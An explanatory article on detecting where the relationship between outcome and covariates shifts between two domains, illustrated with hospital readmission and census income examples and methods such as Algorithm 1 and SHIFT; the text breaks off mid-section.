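# Finding where the relationship between outcome and covariates changes between domains

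## What it means for the relationship to change in one region

A predictive model uses the facts recorded about a case to estimate something not yet known about it. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will come back soon after discharge, and lenders use them to estimate who will default. People usually fit a model to past cases from one setting and then use it in another, such as a second hospital, a neighbouring state or the following year, where it is often less accurate. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) fitted a model of employment status to census records from West Virginia. It was right for 70% of people there, but for only 61% in Maryland.

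The source domain is the setting that supplied the cases for fitting the model, and the target domain is the setting where people use it. P is the distribution of cases in the source, and Q is the distribution in the target. Each case has covariates X, the recorded inputs such as age or number of earlier admissions, and an outcome Y, the quantity to predict.

P and Q can differ in how often each covariate value occurs. For example, the target hospital may have older patients. If patients with the same covariates still have the same chance of each outcome in both places, the difference is a covariate shift. P and Q can also differ in the distribution of the outcome among cases with the same covariates. This is an outcome-conditional shift, also called Y|X shift, concept shift or outcome shift. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022)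 study data that arrive over time. They call this shift real drift and call covariate shift virtual drift.

An outcome-conditional shift may affect only some kinds of cases. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, looked for year-to-year changes in the claims of more than 1.6 million patients. In 2019 the share of patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 0.52% to 0.35% overall, and from 7.5% to 1.8% among patients with congestive heart failure. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had stopped paying for these consultations, and heart failure is more common among Medicare patients.

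Over 1,010 prediction tasks, Ji and colleagues found a change across all patients in 9.7% and a change in some sub-population in 93.0%. The 93.0% may include tasks without an outcome-conditional shift, because their search could use the outcome itself to define a sub-population, and because they counted a task as changed when a model refitted on the new year beat the old one, which can happen for other reasons. Still, the result is decent evidence that a relationship can look stable across all patients while changing in some sub-populations.

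### The difference function and two hospitals

The natural way to write down where the relationship changed is a function of the covariates:

D(x) = E_Q[Y | X = x] − E_P[Y | X = x]

D(x) is the average outcome in the target among cases with covariates x, minus the average outcome in the source among cases with the same covariates. For a yes/no outcome coded as 1 and 0, the averages are probabilities, so D(x) = 0.10 means ten more events per hundred such cases in the target than in the source. A region is a set of covariate values, usually one that a person can state as a rule, such as "age over 65 and two or more earlier admissions". The task is to find regions where D(x) differs from zero by enough to matter.

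Suppose two hospitals have the same mix of patients. At the source hospital, 20% of patients return within 30 days, whatever their covariates. The same is true at the target hospital, except that 35% return among patients over 65 with two or more earlier admissions, who make up one tenth of all patients. So D(x) is 0.15 inside this region and 0 everywhere else. The overall rate at the target hospital is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 35% = 21.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points above the source, and a manager watching only that number might reasonably do nothing.

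Real data are messier than this example, but hospitals do face this situation. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly treats poor and uninsured patients. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by more in some groups.

### Distribution, mean and loss can come apart

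D(x) compares means. An analyst could instead compare the whole distribution of the outcome at x, or the expected loss of a fixed model at x, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. If the distribution is the same in both domains, the mean and expected loss are too. But the distributions can differ even when the means or expected losses are the same.

Jain and Luedtke (2026), in *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects*, give an example in which the distribution of Y given X changes but its mean does not. They compare treated and untreated patients, but the example also works for two domains. In the source, Y is uniform between −1 and 1 whatever the value of X. In the target, Y is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 when X is positive, and falls only between −1 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1 when X is negative. The mean of Y is 0 at every x in both domains, so D(x) = 0 everywhere.

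Suppose a model predicts 0 for everyone. Its expected squared error in the source is 1/3. In the target it is 1/12 where X is positive and 7/12 where X is negative, so if the two halves are equally common, the overall error is again 1/3. An analyst who checked the means and the model's overall error would see no change, although the outcome's distribution changed at every covariate value. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, point to insurance and risk management as fields where the mean and variance are not enough. Insurers, for example, care a good deal about the tails of the outcome distribution.

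For a yes/no outcome, the probability of a yes determines the whole distribution, so comparing means is the same as comparing distributions. Comparing losses is different, because a model's loss can fall even when the relationship changes a lot. Suppose the probability of readmission for some kind of patient falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the model predicts 0 ("will not return") for all such patients. Its error rate falls from 30% to 10%.

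The squared error of a probability forecast makes the pattern exact. If the model forecasts f and the true probability is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to f² + p(1 − 2f). When p changes by D(x), the loss therefore changes by

D(x) × (1 − 2f(x))

A forecast below one half has a higher loss when the outcome becomes more common and a lower loss when it becomes rarer. A forecast of exactly one half has a loss of 0.25 whatever p is, so its loss stays the same when the relationship changes. In the two-hospital example the forecast is 0.2 for everyone, and inside the region the loss rises by 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, from 0.16 to 0.25.

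A model's loss can also fall when the model is out of date. For the earlier patients whose probability fell from 0.3 to 0.1, a model that still forecasts 0.3, which was correct in the source, sees its squared error fall from 0.21 to 0.13. A forecast of 0.1 would lower the error to 0.09.

Ji and colleagues found an example of this when predicting who would have a colonoscopy. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The model fitted to 2019 data had a higher AUC on 2020 patients than on 2019 patients, yet a model fitted to 2020 data did much better still. When they predicted abnormal results on a blood-clotting test, the 2017 model did worse in 2018, but a model fitted to 2018 data was no better, so refitting would not have helped. Tracking only the old model's score flagged 72 tasks, of which 35 failed their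 criterion for a new model outperforming the old one, and missed 61 tasks that met it.

Which quantity to compare depends on what the analyst has to decide. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should use the model's risk to separate harmful shifts from benign ones, since many shifts do a model no real damage. That seems right for deciding whether to switch a model off. But risk is a poor guide to what differs between two hospitals, because it depends on which model was running. D(x), or the whole distribution, is better for that question.

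### Why raw rates inside a region mislead

Computing a region's outcome rate in each domain and subtracting one from the other worked for the two hospitals only because their patient mixes were identical.

In another example with two hospitals, the region is "over 65". Patients there with no emergency visit in the past year return 10% of the time, and those with at least one return 40% of the time. Both rates are the same at both hospitals, so D(x) = 0 throughout the region. At the source, the two groups are equally common, so the region's rate is 25%. At the target, 20% of the over-65s had no emergency visit and 80% had at least one, so the region's rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. The region's rate differs by nine points between the hospitals even though there is no outcome-conditional shift.

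Mixing can also hide a real change. If the two rates at the target were 20% and 45%, both higher than at the source, and 80% of the target's over-65s had no emergency visit, the region's rate would be 25% at both hospitals.

For any region A the raw gap splits into two parts. Write m_P(x) for the source mean E_P[Y | X = x]. Then

E_Q[Y | A] − E_P[Y | A] = E_Q[D(X) | A] + (E_Q[m_P(X) | A] − E_P[m_P(X) | A])

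The term with D is the part due to a change in the outcome given the covariates, averaged over the target's patients. The bracketed term is the part due to the patient mix, and it accounts for all nine points in the example. Singh and colleagues apply the same identity to a model's loss instead of the outcome, so a difference in a model's accuracy within a subgroup can also be due to the mix. The same problem arises in drug trials run in several countries. If patients with the same covariates respond alike everywhere, a gap between regional averages comes mainly from who enrolled. *Consistency Assessment of Regional Treatment Effect for Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2026) corrects for this by averaging one region's covariate-specific effects over the other regions' patients before comparing.

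Reweighting adjusts the raw source data to match the target's mix of covariates. The density ratio q(x)/p(x) is how many times as often covariates x occur in the target as in the source. For patients with no emergency visit it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and for the others it is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Weighting each source patient by this ratio gives a source rate for the region of 0.5 × 0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 40% = 34%. This matches the target rate, so the apparent change disappears.

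Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) state in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that the outcome Y has the same distribution given the covariates X in two domains exactly when the joint distribution of (X, Y) in one domain equals that in the other after weighting by the density ratio of the covariates. If these weights are correct, any remaining difference between the joint distributions is a change in the distribution of Y given X.

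Counting is enough to estimate the density ratio when there are only two groups, but dozens of covariates require a model. The usual method, which appears in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) and many other places, is to pool the two samples and train a classifier to tell target cases from source cases. If the classifier gives a case with covariates x the probability c(x) of coming from the target, the density ratio is c(x)/(1 − c(x)), multiplied by the source sample size divided by the target sample size. The classifier is a nuisance model, meaning that it is not of interest in itself but its errors affect the answer.

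Fitting one model per domain and comparing the two can still mistake a difference in covariates for a change in the relationship. Suppose the true relationship is the same curve in two hospitals, and the analyst fits a straight line in each. The best line depends on where the patients lie along the curve, so hospitals with different mixes of patients get different lines. Hinder and colleagues prove more generally that covariate shift alone can change which model is best for linear regression with squared error, but not for decision trees or nearest-neighbour methods.

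Whether a difference in readmission rates counts as an outcome-conditional shift depends on which covariates the hospitals recorded. If neither hospital records emergency visits, nobody can reweight by them. The readmission rate given the recorded covariates is then 25% at one hospital and 34% at the other, and the same nine-point difference counts as an outcome-conditional shift.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, suspect that this is why such shifts are so common in tables of census and traffic data. In 87.2% of the 169 source–target pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, they attributed over half of the fall to outcome-conditional shift. When they added a covariate labelled "ENG" to a model that predicts income, the drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. A large D(x) in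 a region may therefore be due to a missing covariate rather than to patients who respond differently.

### Where the two domains overlap

D(x) is the difference between two averages, so both must exist. If the source hospital has no maternity ward, there is no source readmission rate for women who have just given birth. In Hu and Lei's formal statement, a domain's outcome distribution is arbitrary at covariate values that never occur there, so comparing the domains at those values is meaningless. D(x) is therefore defined only on the common support, the covariate values that occur in both domains.

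Software will often report a difference outside the common support anyway. A straight line fitted to source patients aged 20 to 60 gives a prediction for a patient of 85, and subtracting it from the target's rate at 85 gives an apparent D(x), but that value comes from assuming the line continues past 60. The analyst can still validly measure how well the model performs on the target's patients outside the common support. Cai and colleagues do this, but they attribute any poor performance there to covariate shift, because there is no source relationship to compare with the target's.

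Estimates become gradually less reliable near the edge of the common support. At a density ratio of 100, one source patient stands in for a hundred, so the estimate depends on whether that one patient happened to return. To address this, Cai and colleagues give most weight to covariate values that are likely in both domains, and treat cases as common when the domain classifier cannot confidently assign them to either.

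Even well inside the common support, most exact combinations of covariates occur once or never. Ji and colleagues cited their more than 15,000 covariates as a reason for not comparing the conditional distributions directly. Any estimate of D(x) has to use data from similar cases, through a fitted model or by grouping cases into regions.

### Chance, and how tests guard against it

Hospitals observe patients' outcomes rather than the underlying probabilities, so a gap between two samples may be due to chance. In the running example, a sample of 200 patients from each hospital would include about 20 in the region, with four expected readmissions at the source and seven at the target. A statistical test is a rule for deciding when a gap is too large to attribute to chance. Its type I error is the probability of reporting a difference when there is none, which analysts commonly cap at 5%. A conditional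 two-sample test takes a sample from each domain and checks whether the outcome given the covariates has the same distribution in both.

Power is the chance of reporting a difference that exists, and it depends on how large the difference is, how many cases it affects and how much data there is. A test that never reports a difference has no type I error, but it also has no power. Many users do not want tiny differences reported. Singh and colleagues ask a domain expert to set a tolerance (the smallest change worth reporting) and a minimum subgroup size in advance. The region in the two-hospital example counts with a tolerance of five points and a minimum size of 5% of patients, but not with a tolerance of 20 points.

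Searching for a region can also produce false positives. An analyst who tests a hundred unchanged regions, each at the 5% level, should expect about five to look changed, and the most striking of them will look very convincing in the data used for the search. The standard protection is sample splitting, in which the analyst uses one part of the data to choose the region and fit any nuisance models, then tests only that region on the remaining cases. This reduces power because each step has fewer cases.

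Researchers have taken five approaches, which differ first in the kind of answer they seek. Some researchers want a rule that a person can read, such as "over 65 with two or more earlier admissions". Others want a subgroup in which a test on fresh data has given evidence that the model's accuracy fell by more than the tolerance. Some want to establish first whether the relationship changed at all. Others want a verdict at each covariate value, so that a doctor could ask about a particular kind of patient. Still others want a list of the variables involved in the change instead of a region.

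## Fitting both relationships and describing where they differ

After comparing 22 training methods on census and traffic data in more than 86,000 configurations, Liu and colleagues argue that someone facing an outcome-conditional shift first needs a readable description of the cases it affects. Some of the methods try to make a model robust in advance. For example, distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to do well on the worst distribution within some distance of the source. No robust method helped consistently, and the ranking of methods changed from one pair of domains to the next. Ensembles of decision trees did well on the target in six of seven settings, but their accuracy fell from source to target at least as much as that of other methods.

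Source accuracy was also a poor guide to target accuracy when the relationship between outcome and covariates changed. In a covariate shift that Liu and colleagues constructed by resampling people by age, a linear fit on source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy across configurations. From California to Puerto Rico, where the relationship changed, it explained 19%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, extended the comparison to 45 methods and 172 pairs of domains and again found the robust methods no better than ordinary ones.

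Liu and colleagues argue that robust methods build in assumptions about the shift that developers rarely check against data. If no training method can be relied on, somebody has to decide which data to collect or which covariate to add, and knowing which cases changed makes that much easier. They therefore propose a simple procedure, Algorithm 1, which fits one model per domain, measures how far apart the two models' predictions are for each case, and uses a small decision tree to describe where the difference is large. The procedure needs outcomes from the target domain, so it cannot detect a change before the model is in use there.

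### Giving both samples the same mix of cases

Like the density-ratio method, the algorithm starts with a classifier that tells source cases from target cases. Let π(x) be its probability that a case with covariates x came from the target. Liu and colleagues use XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it, but any other classifier would work.

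The density-ratio method then weights the source to look like the target. Liu and colleagues instead weight both samples to look like a third distribution, which they take from Cai and colleagues:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is the shared distribution. It is large where x is common in both domains, small where x is rare in either, and zero where x is missing from either, so covariate values outside the common support drop out.

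To turn the source into s, each source case needs a weight proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and each target case needs one proportional to p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The classifier supplies both. If α is the target's share of the pooled cases, the weights are

w_P(x) = π(x) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))]

w_Q(x) = (1 − π(x)) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))]

When the two samples are the same size, α is one half and the weights simplify to 2π(x) for source cases and 2(1 − π(x)) for target cases. Source patients get more weight the more they resemble target patients, and target patients get more weight the more they resemble source patients.

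In the earlier example of the over-65s, 50% of patients at the source hospital and 20% at the target had no emergency visit. At both hospitals, the readmission rate was 10% for patients without a visit and 40% for patients with one. The formula for s gives 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.143 for patients without a visit and 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.308 for patients with one, so after rescaling, the shared distribution puts 32% of its weight on patients without a visit and 68% on patients with one. Under this distribution, both hospitals have a readmission rate of about 30.5% in the region, whereas their raw rates differed by nine points.

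These weights are also much less extreme than density ratios. A source patient whose covariates are 100 times as common in the target has a density ratio of 100. Under the shared distribution, that patient's weight is proportional to 100/101, about twice the weight of a patient whose covariates are equally common in both domains.

Cai and colleagues list other formulas for s. One takes the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which would give shares of 29% and 71% in the example. Another keeps only the cases whose density ratio is not too extreme, but the analyst has to pick an arbitrary cut-off. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions depended little on the choice of formula.

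### Two fits and a tree

The next step is to fit two models that predict the outcome from the covariates, f_P on the weighted source cases and f_Q on the weighted target cases.

Without weights, a difference in patient mix alone can make the two fits differ, as with the straight lines fitted to a curve in the first section. Weighting gives both samples the same mix of covariates. If the relationship is also the same, the weighted samples come from the same joint distribution, so the best model in any class, such as the best straight line, is the same for both. Any remaining gap between f_P and f_Q comes from chance or from a real change in the relationship.

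The algorithm then computes |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| for every case in both samples and fits a shallow decision tree h(x) to these distances. A decision tree sorts cases into leaves by asking yes/no questions about their covariates, and here it predicts the average distance in each leaf. The fit uses the shared-distribution weights again, rescaled to sum to one within each domain so that a large source sample does not outweigh a small target sample. The algorithm outputs every leaf where h(x) is at least b, a threshold that serves as the tolerance. Each leaf is defined by a short list of conditions, so a person can read it as a rule.

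Taking the absolute value of each difference keeps opposite changes from cancelling. If readmissions rose by 15 points for half the patients in a leaf and fell by 15 points for the other half, the signed differences would average to zero and the leaf would look unchanged.

Standard trees choose each split to minimise the squared error that remains in the two new groups. An appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper shows why this suits the purpose. The total variance of the distances in a group is fixed, and it equals the average variance inside the two new groups plus the variance between their means. Making the first part as small as possible therefore makes the second as large as possible. For two groups containing shares a and 1 − a of the cases, with mean distances m₁ and m₂, the variance between the means is

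a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₂)²

The best split is the one that most sharply separates cases with a large distance from cases with a small one, taking into account how many cases fall on each side.

The two hospitals in the running example differ only in the readmission rate of patients over 65 with two or more earlier admissions, which is 20% at the source and 35% at the target. The hospitals have the same patient mix, so the classifier cannot tell them apart and every case gets the same weight. If the fits were perfect, the distance would be 0.15 for the tenth of patients in the region and zero for everyone else.

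Suppose also that 30% of all patients are over 65 and 20% have two or more earlier admissions. If the tree splits on admissions, the patients with two or more have an average distance of 0.075, since half of them are over 65, and the rest have an average of zero. The score is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0009. If it splits on age, the averages are 0.05 and zero, and the score is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.05² = 0.0005. The tree therefore splits on admissions first, and then on age among the patients with two or more. The resulting leaf has a distance of 0.15, and with b = 0.05 the algorithm returns exactly the right region.

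Because of the factor a(1 − a), a small group needs a very large change to be split off. A group containing 1% of patients with a change of 30 points scores 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3² = 0.00089, just below the score of the admissions split, although its change is twice as large as any in the example. This is sensible for a manager who cares about total readmissions, but less so for someone looking for a rare group to whom something bad has happened.

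### The rules for California and Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. The task was to predict from nine covariates whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When they trained on 20,000 people in California, accuracy dropped by 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and they attributed 89% of that drop to an outcome-conditional shift.

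They ran the search with two model classes, XGBoost and a multilayer perceptron, which is a basic neural network. Each run produced a rule for the region with the largest differences:

| Condition | Rule from XGBoost | Rule from the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | female | female |
| Age | 31 or over | 39 or over |
| Weekly working hours | 34.5 to 49.5 | over 35.5 |
| Education | college or above | college or above |
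| Occupation | management, business, finance, law, education, entertainment | no condition |

Liu and colleagues describe the region as college-educated people in business and educational roles. They reason that these jobs need communication skills, and that the main language is English in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico. They therefore added a covariate for English proficiency, which removed most of the drop. Namkoong's slides for a talk on this work, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, also describe the region as occupations that require language.

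The rules support this reading less firmly than the summary suggests. Only the XGBoost rule includes occupation. Both rules apply only to women, and neither the summary nor the language explanation accounts for that. Adding English proficiency did shrink the overall drop in accuracy, which is good evidence that language matters. But the published result measures accuracy for everyone in Puerto Rico, so it does not show whether the difference closed for the women the rules describe.

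The $50,000 cut-off may also explain parts of both rules, because a region found with a yes/no outcome partly reflects where the cut-off falls. Suppose that every wage in Puerto Rico were 40% below the Californian wage for the same kind of person. Only people who earn between $50,000 and about $83,000 in California would move from above the cut-off to below it. The algorithm would return that band of people, most likely full-time workers with degrees, even though wages were lower by the same proportion for everyone. Something like this is plausible, since 41% of the Californians in the data earned more than $50,000 and only 11% of the Puerto Ricans did.

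A large difference does not mean that the old model does worse there either, because a model's error can also fall when the relationship changes, as the first section showed. Here the error falls wherever the Californian model predicts "under $50,000" and high incomes are rarer in Puerto Rico than in California. Liu and colleagues, however, write that a distance of at least b suggests a region where the model may lose at least b in performance.

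### How far to trust the details of a rule

The two rules come from data on the same people, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the model class while keeping the data fixed. They have the same conditions on sex and education and nearly the same minimum working hours. A 45-year-old woman with a degree who manages a shop for 40 hours a week falls in both regions. If she were 35, she would be only in the XGBoost region. If she were a 45-year-old engineer, she would be only in the neural network region. An organisation that surveyed one region would therefore reach a noticeably different group than if it surveyed the other.

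The gap between 31 and 39 is about what one should expect when a relationship changes gradually with age. If ages are spread evenly between 20 and 80 and the distance between the two fits rises steadily over that range, the best single cut is at 50. A cut at 42 scores 93% as well by the formula above, so a little noise can move the cut by eight years. The reported age looks equally precise whether the change is abrupt or gradual, so age 31 in the XGBoost rule is probably best read as "not the youngest workers".

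The occupation condition is more suspect than the others because the tree had more chances to fit noise when choosing it. A tree can split an age range of 70 years in 69 places, but it can divide 20 occupation groups in two in 524,287 ways, and it keeps the split that looks best in the sample. Some of the six occupations may be on the list by chance.

Trees are also unstable because each split determines which cases are available to the splits below it. In the two-hospital example, the admissions split scored clearly higher than the age split, 0.0009 to 0.0005. Had the scores been nearly equal, a handful of different patients could have put age at the top. That would matter little in the example, since the tree would have the same two conditions in the other order. It matters more when covariates overlap in meaning, as age and number of prescriptions do, because a tree that has split on one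 often gains little by splitting on the other. Two samples from the same hospitals could then give rules that name different covariates but cover mostly the same patients.

An analyst can check for this by drawing many random resamples of the cases, running the whole algorithm on each, and counting how often each condition appears. Liu and colleagues show one rule per model class. Agreement between those rules suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of model class. But both classes were fitted to the same sample, whose peculiarities could affect both rules, so this is weaker evidence than agreement between samples would be.

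### What noise does to an absolute difference

The two-hospital example used perfect fits, so it did not show the main statistical problem. Real fits have errors, and taking the absolute value turns errors in either direction into positive distances.

Suppose the error in f_P(x) − f_Q(x) is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Where nothing has changed, the average distance is 0.1 × √(2/π), or about 0.08. Where the true difference is 0.15, the average distance is about 0.16. With b = 0.10, the algorithm still finds the right region in the two-hospital example, but with b = 0.05, the threshold that worked before, it returns every patient in the hospital. Reducing this bias requires more accurate fits, because the distances are positive and do not cancel when averaged over more patients in a leaf.

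The bias is larger where there is less data, so it can change the shape of the tree, and the analyst cannot correct for it just by raising the threshold. In a group with 50 patients at each hospital and a true readmission rate of 20% at both, chance alone gives the two observed rates an average distance of 0.064. With 2,000 patients at each hospital, the average distance is 0.010. A tree fitted to these distances may therefore separate the small group from the large one and label the small group as changed. The shared distribution gives less weight to covariate values that are rare in one domain and common in the other, but it does not reduce this problem for a group that is rare in both.

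Overfitting makes this worse. Suppose that f_Q's prediction for each target patient is that patient's own outcome, 1 or 0, while f_P correctly predicts 0.2. The distance is 0.8 for the 20% who return and 0.2 for the others, so it averages 0.32 even though the relationship has not changed. The algorithm is vulnerable to this because it fits the tree to the same cases on which it trained f_P and f_Q. When Liu and colleagues had few target cases, XGBoost and a similar program, LightGBM, easily overfitted f_Q, so they switched to a random forest, which averages many trees grown on random resamples of the data.

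Because target samples are often small, they also sketch a version without f_Q. It fits the tree to |Y − f_P(X)|, the distance between each target case's actual outcome and the source model's prediction. For a yes/no outcome, this is exactly what the original algorithm computes when f_Q has memorised the target, so it has the same flaw in full. In the two-hospital example, the changed region would have an average distance of 0.41 and the other patients 0.32. But if the hospitals also had an unchanged group in which half the patients return, that group would average 0.50 and rank above the changed region, because its outcomes are the hardest to predict.

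Dropping the absolute value removes this flaw. The average of Y − f_P(X) among target cases with covariates x equals D(x) when f_P is accurate, and positive and negative errors cancel within a leaf. But real changes in opposite directions also cancel unless the tree separates them.

Algorithm 1 returns a region whenever some leaf reaches b, without estimating how often that would happen if the relationship were the same in both domains. Liu and colleagues call the study a "(heuristic) vignette" and say it is not meant as rigorous scientific analysis. They treat a region as a starting point for someone who knows the setting. Their idea of adding English proficiency came from their own knowledge of the two places, and they warn that using regions without checking them could harm vulnerable groups.

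This is a fair defence when a lead is easy to follow up. Looking for a missing covariate in a census database takes about an afternoon, and the result shows whether the idea was any good. The defence is weaker when acting on the rule is a bigger commitment, as when a hospital changes how it treats the patients in a region. It also depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Someone who knows two places well can probably think of an explanation for almost any region, including one produced by noise, so a plausible explanation adds little evidence that the region is real.

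### Treating the domain as a treatment

Medical statisticians have long worked on a problem with the same mathematical form. To learn which patients a drug works for, they estimate the average outcome of treated patients with covariates x minus the average outcome of untreated patients with the same covariates. If "treated" means "comes from the target" and "untreated" means "comes from the source", this difference is D(x). The domain classifier π(x) becomes the propensity score, the probability that a patient with covariates x receives the treatment. Cai and colleagues say that weighting schemes from causal inference motivated their shared distribution, because those schemes concentrate on patients who are similar enough to compare.

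To conclude that a drug caused a difference, a statistician has to assume that doctors did not choose who got it based on something unrecorded. Describing how two hospitals differ does not require this assumption, because D(x) is defined by the recorded covariates. The assumption becomes relevant again when the analyst tries to explain the difference. English proficiency, for example, was an unrecorded covariate that explained much of one such difference.

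Fitting one model per group and subtracting is a standard method, but it is known to give misleading differences even when both models predict well. Suppose again that among the over-65s, the true rates at both hospitals are 10% for patients without an emergency visit and 40% for those with one. With plenty of source data, f_P recovers both rates. With little target data, a regularised model pulls its predictions towards the overall average, so f_Q might be 17.5% and 32.5%. Subtracting f_P from f_Q gives a rise of 7.5 points for patients without an emergency visit and a fall of 7.5 points for the others, but neither change is real. The risk is greatest when the source sample is much larger than the target sample, as is usual when a model has just been moved to a new site.

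One remedy is to correct the difference with the errors that the two models make on actual cases. Let T be 1 for target cases and 0 for source cases, and compute for each case

Γ = f_Q(x) − f_P(x) + (T/π(x)) × (Y − f_Q(x)) − ((1 − T)/(1 − π(x))) × (Y − f_P(x))

For patients with an emergency visit, f_Q − f_P is −7.5 points. Their actual rate at the target is 7.5 points above f_Q, so the correction adds 7.5 points on average and the result is zero, the correct value. The average of Γ at x equals D(x) if either both outcome models are right or the classifier is right, as long as the analyst fits them on other cases. A single value of Γ is extremely noisy, so it is useful only as an average over many cases, and dividing by π(x) and 1 − π(x) makes it even noisier near the edge of the common support. But Γ can be positive or negative and its errors cancel, so a tree fitted to it does not have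 the upward bias of a tree fitted to absolute differences.

Causal trees calculate the difference between treated and untreated averages inside each candidate leaf and choose the splits that make this difference vary most between leaves. The common "honest" version uses sample splitting to estimate the difference in each leaf from cases that were not used to choose the splits. Suppose that each hospital in the running example has 2,000 patients and the analyst keeps half of them back. The region then contains about 100 held-back patients per hospital, of whom about 20 return at the source and 35 at the target. The estimated difference is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 27 points. For a region where nothing changed, the estimate would be zero on average. The 15-point estimate and its interval are more useful to a manager than a distance of 0.16 with unknown noise, although the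 interval is wide and half of the data went into choosing the rule.

Causal forests average many such trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Averaging smooths out arbitrary cut points such as 31 or 39 and gives an estimate of D(x), with a standard error, for each kind of patient. However, a forest has too many trees to read as a rule. An analyst can get a rule by fitting one shallow tree to the forest's estimates, but its cut points will again depend somewhat on the sample.

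All of these methods compare means, so for an outcome such as hospital costs they would miss a change that makes very expensive stays more common without changing the average cost for each kind of patient.

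## Testing whether any subgroup suffers a large loss of accuracy

Algorithm 1 returns a region whenever its two fitted models differ enough somewhere, which can happen by chance in small samples. Singh and colleagues propose a stricter method, SHIFT (Subgroup-scanning Hierarchical Inference Framework for performance drifT). It reports a region only if a test on data not used in the search supports it. The region must also be large enough, and the model's accuracy must have fallen enough there, to matter in practice.

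They prefer a test to an estimate of the difference at every covariate value because a yes/no question needs less data. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023), by some of the same researchers, had already made this argument for calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed rates. With more covariates, each subgroup contains fewer cases, so a badly calibrated one is hard to find. Testing whether any such subgroup exists is easier, and the result helps to decide whether an analysis that needs more data is worthwhile. That is a good reason to start with a test, although people who learn that some subgroup is affected will usually want to know which one.

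### The hypothesis

SHIFT compares the losses of one fixed model f in the two domains. Write 0 for the source and 1 for the target, so that E_1 is an average over target cases. The expected losses at covariates x are

Z_0(x) = E_0[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | X = x] and Z_1(x) = E_1[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | X = x]

Singh and colleagues use the misclassification loss in all their experiments. This loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so Z_0(x) and Z_1(x) are error rates. If the model in the two-hospital example predicts "will not return" for everyone, its error rate is the readmission rate. Z_0(x) is then 0.20 for every patient, while Z_1(x) is 0.35 for patients over 65 with two or more earlier admissions and 0.20 for everyone else.

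A domain expert sets the tolerance τ, here a rise in loss, in advance. The minimum subgroup size, ε, is a share of the cases. These thresholds are meant to prevent alarm fatigue, where staff stop responding because most alarms are trivial. Singh and colleagues suggest that in health care even a change of one or two points may matter, and recommend choosing ε so that the smallest subgroup has at least 100 cases.

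The null hypothesis for outcome-conditional shift is that, for every subgroup A containing at least a share ε of the cases in both domains,

E_1[Z_1(X) − Z_0(X) | X ∈ A] ≤ τ

Both losses are averaged over the target's cases, so a difference in patient mix cannot raise this quantity. In the example, with τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the null hypothesis is false because a tenth of patients have a rise of 0.15.

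The null hypothesis can be false even when the affected subgroup is smaller than the minimum size ε, although Singh and colleagues write in an appendix that it is true in that case. Suppose the error rate rises by 30 points for 2% of patients and stays the same for everyone else. A subgroup made up of those patients and another 3% of patients has an average rise of 12 points, so the null hypothesis is false at ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.05.

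### Reducing every subgroup to one

Let h_A(x) be 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is equivalent to

sup E_1[(Z_1(X) − Z_0(X) − τ) h_A(X)] ≤ 0

where the supremum is the largest value over all allowed subgroups. For any one subgroup, the expectation equals its share of target cases times the amount by which its average rise exceeds τ. For the region in the two hospitals this is 0.1 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.01.

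There are infinitely many subgroups, but if the minimum size is set aside, the one with the largest value is easy to describe. It contains every x where Z_1(x) − Z_0(x) is above τ and no others, since adding any other case would lower the total. Singh and colleagues therefore don't search through subgroups at all. They split the data from each domain in two and use one half for training. On that half they fit a model of the outcome in each domain, convert the fitted probabilities into expected losses Ẑ_0 and Ẑ_1, and define a detector:

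ĥ(x) = 1 if Ẑ_1(x) − Ẑ_0(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

This is much like the subtraction in Algorithm 1 and is also vulnerable to noise. In SHIFT, however, the marked set is only a candidate, and the analyst tests that one set on the other half of the data. The published formula for the detector includes τ but not ε, so the analyst also has to check that the marked set is large enough.

### Correcting the estimate on the held-back cases

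The obvious way to estimate the rise in loss is to average the model's actual loss minus Ẑ_0(X), the loss expected for the same case at the source, over the held-back target cases in the marked set. Any error in Ẑ_0 then directly biases the estimate. Suppose the error rate for some group is 30% at both hospitals, but Ẑ_0 gives 24% for the source. The estimated rise would be six percentage points, which is above the tolerance, although the error rate did not change.

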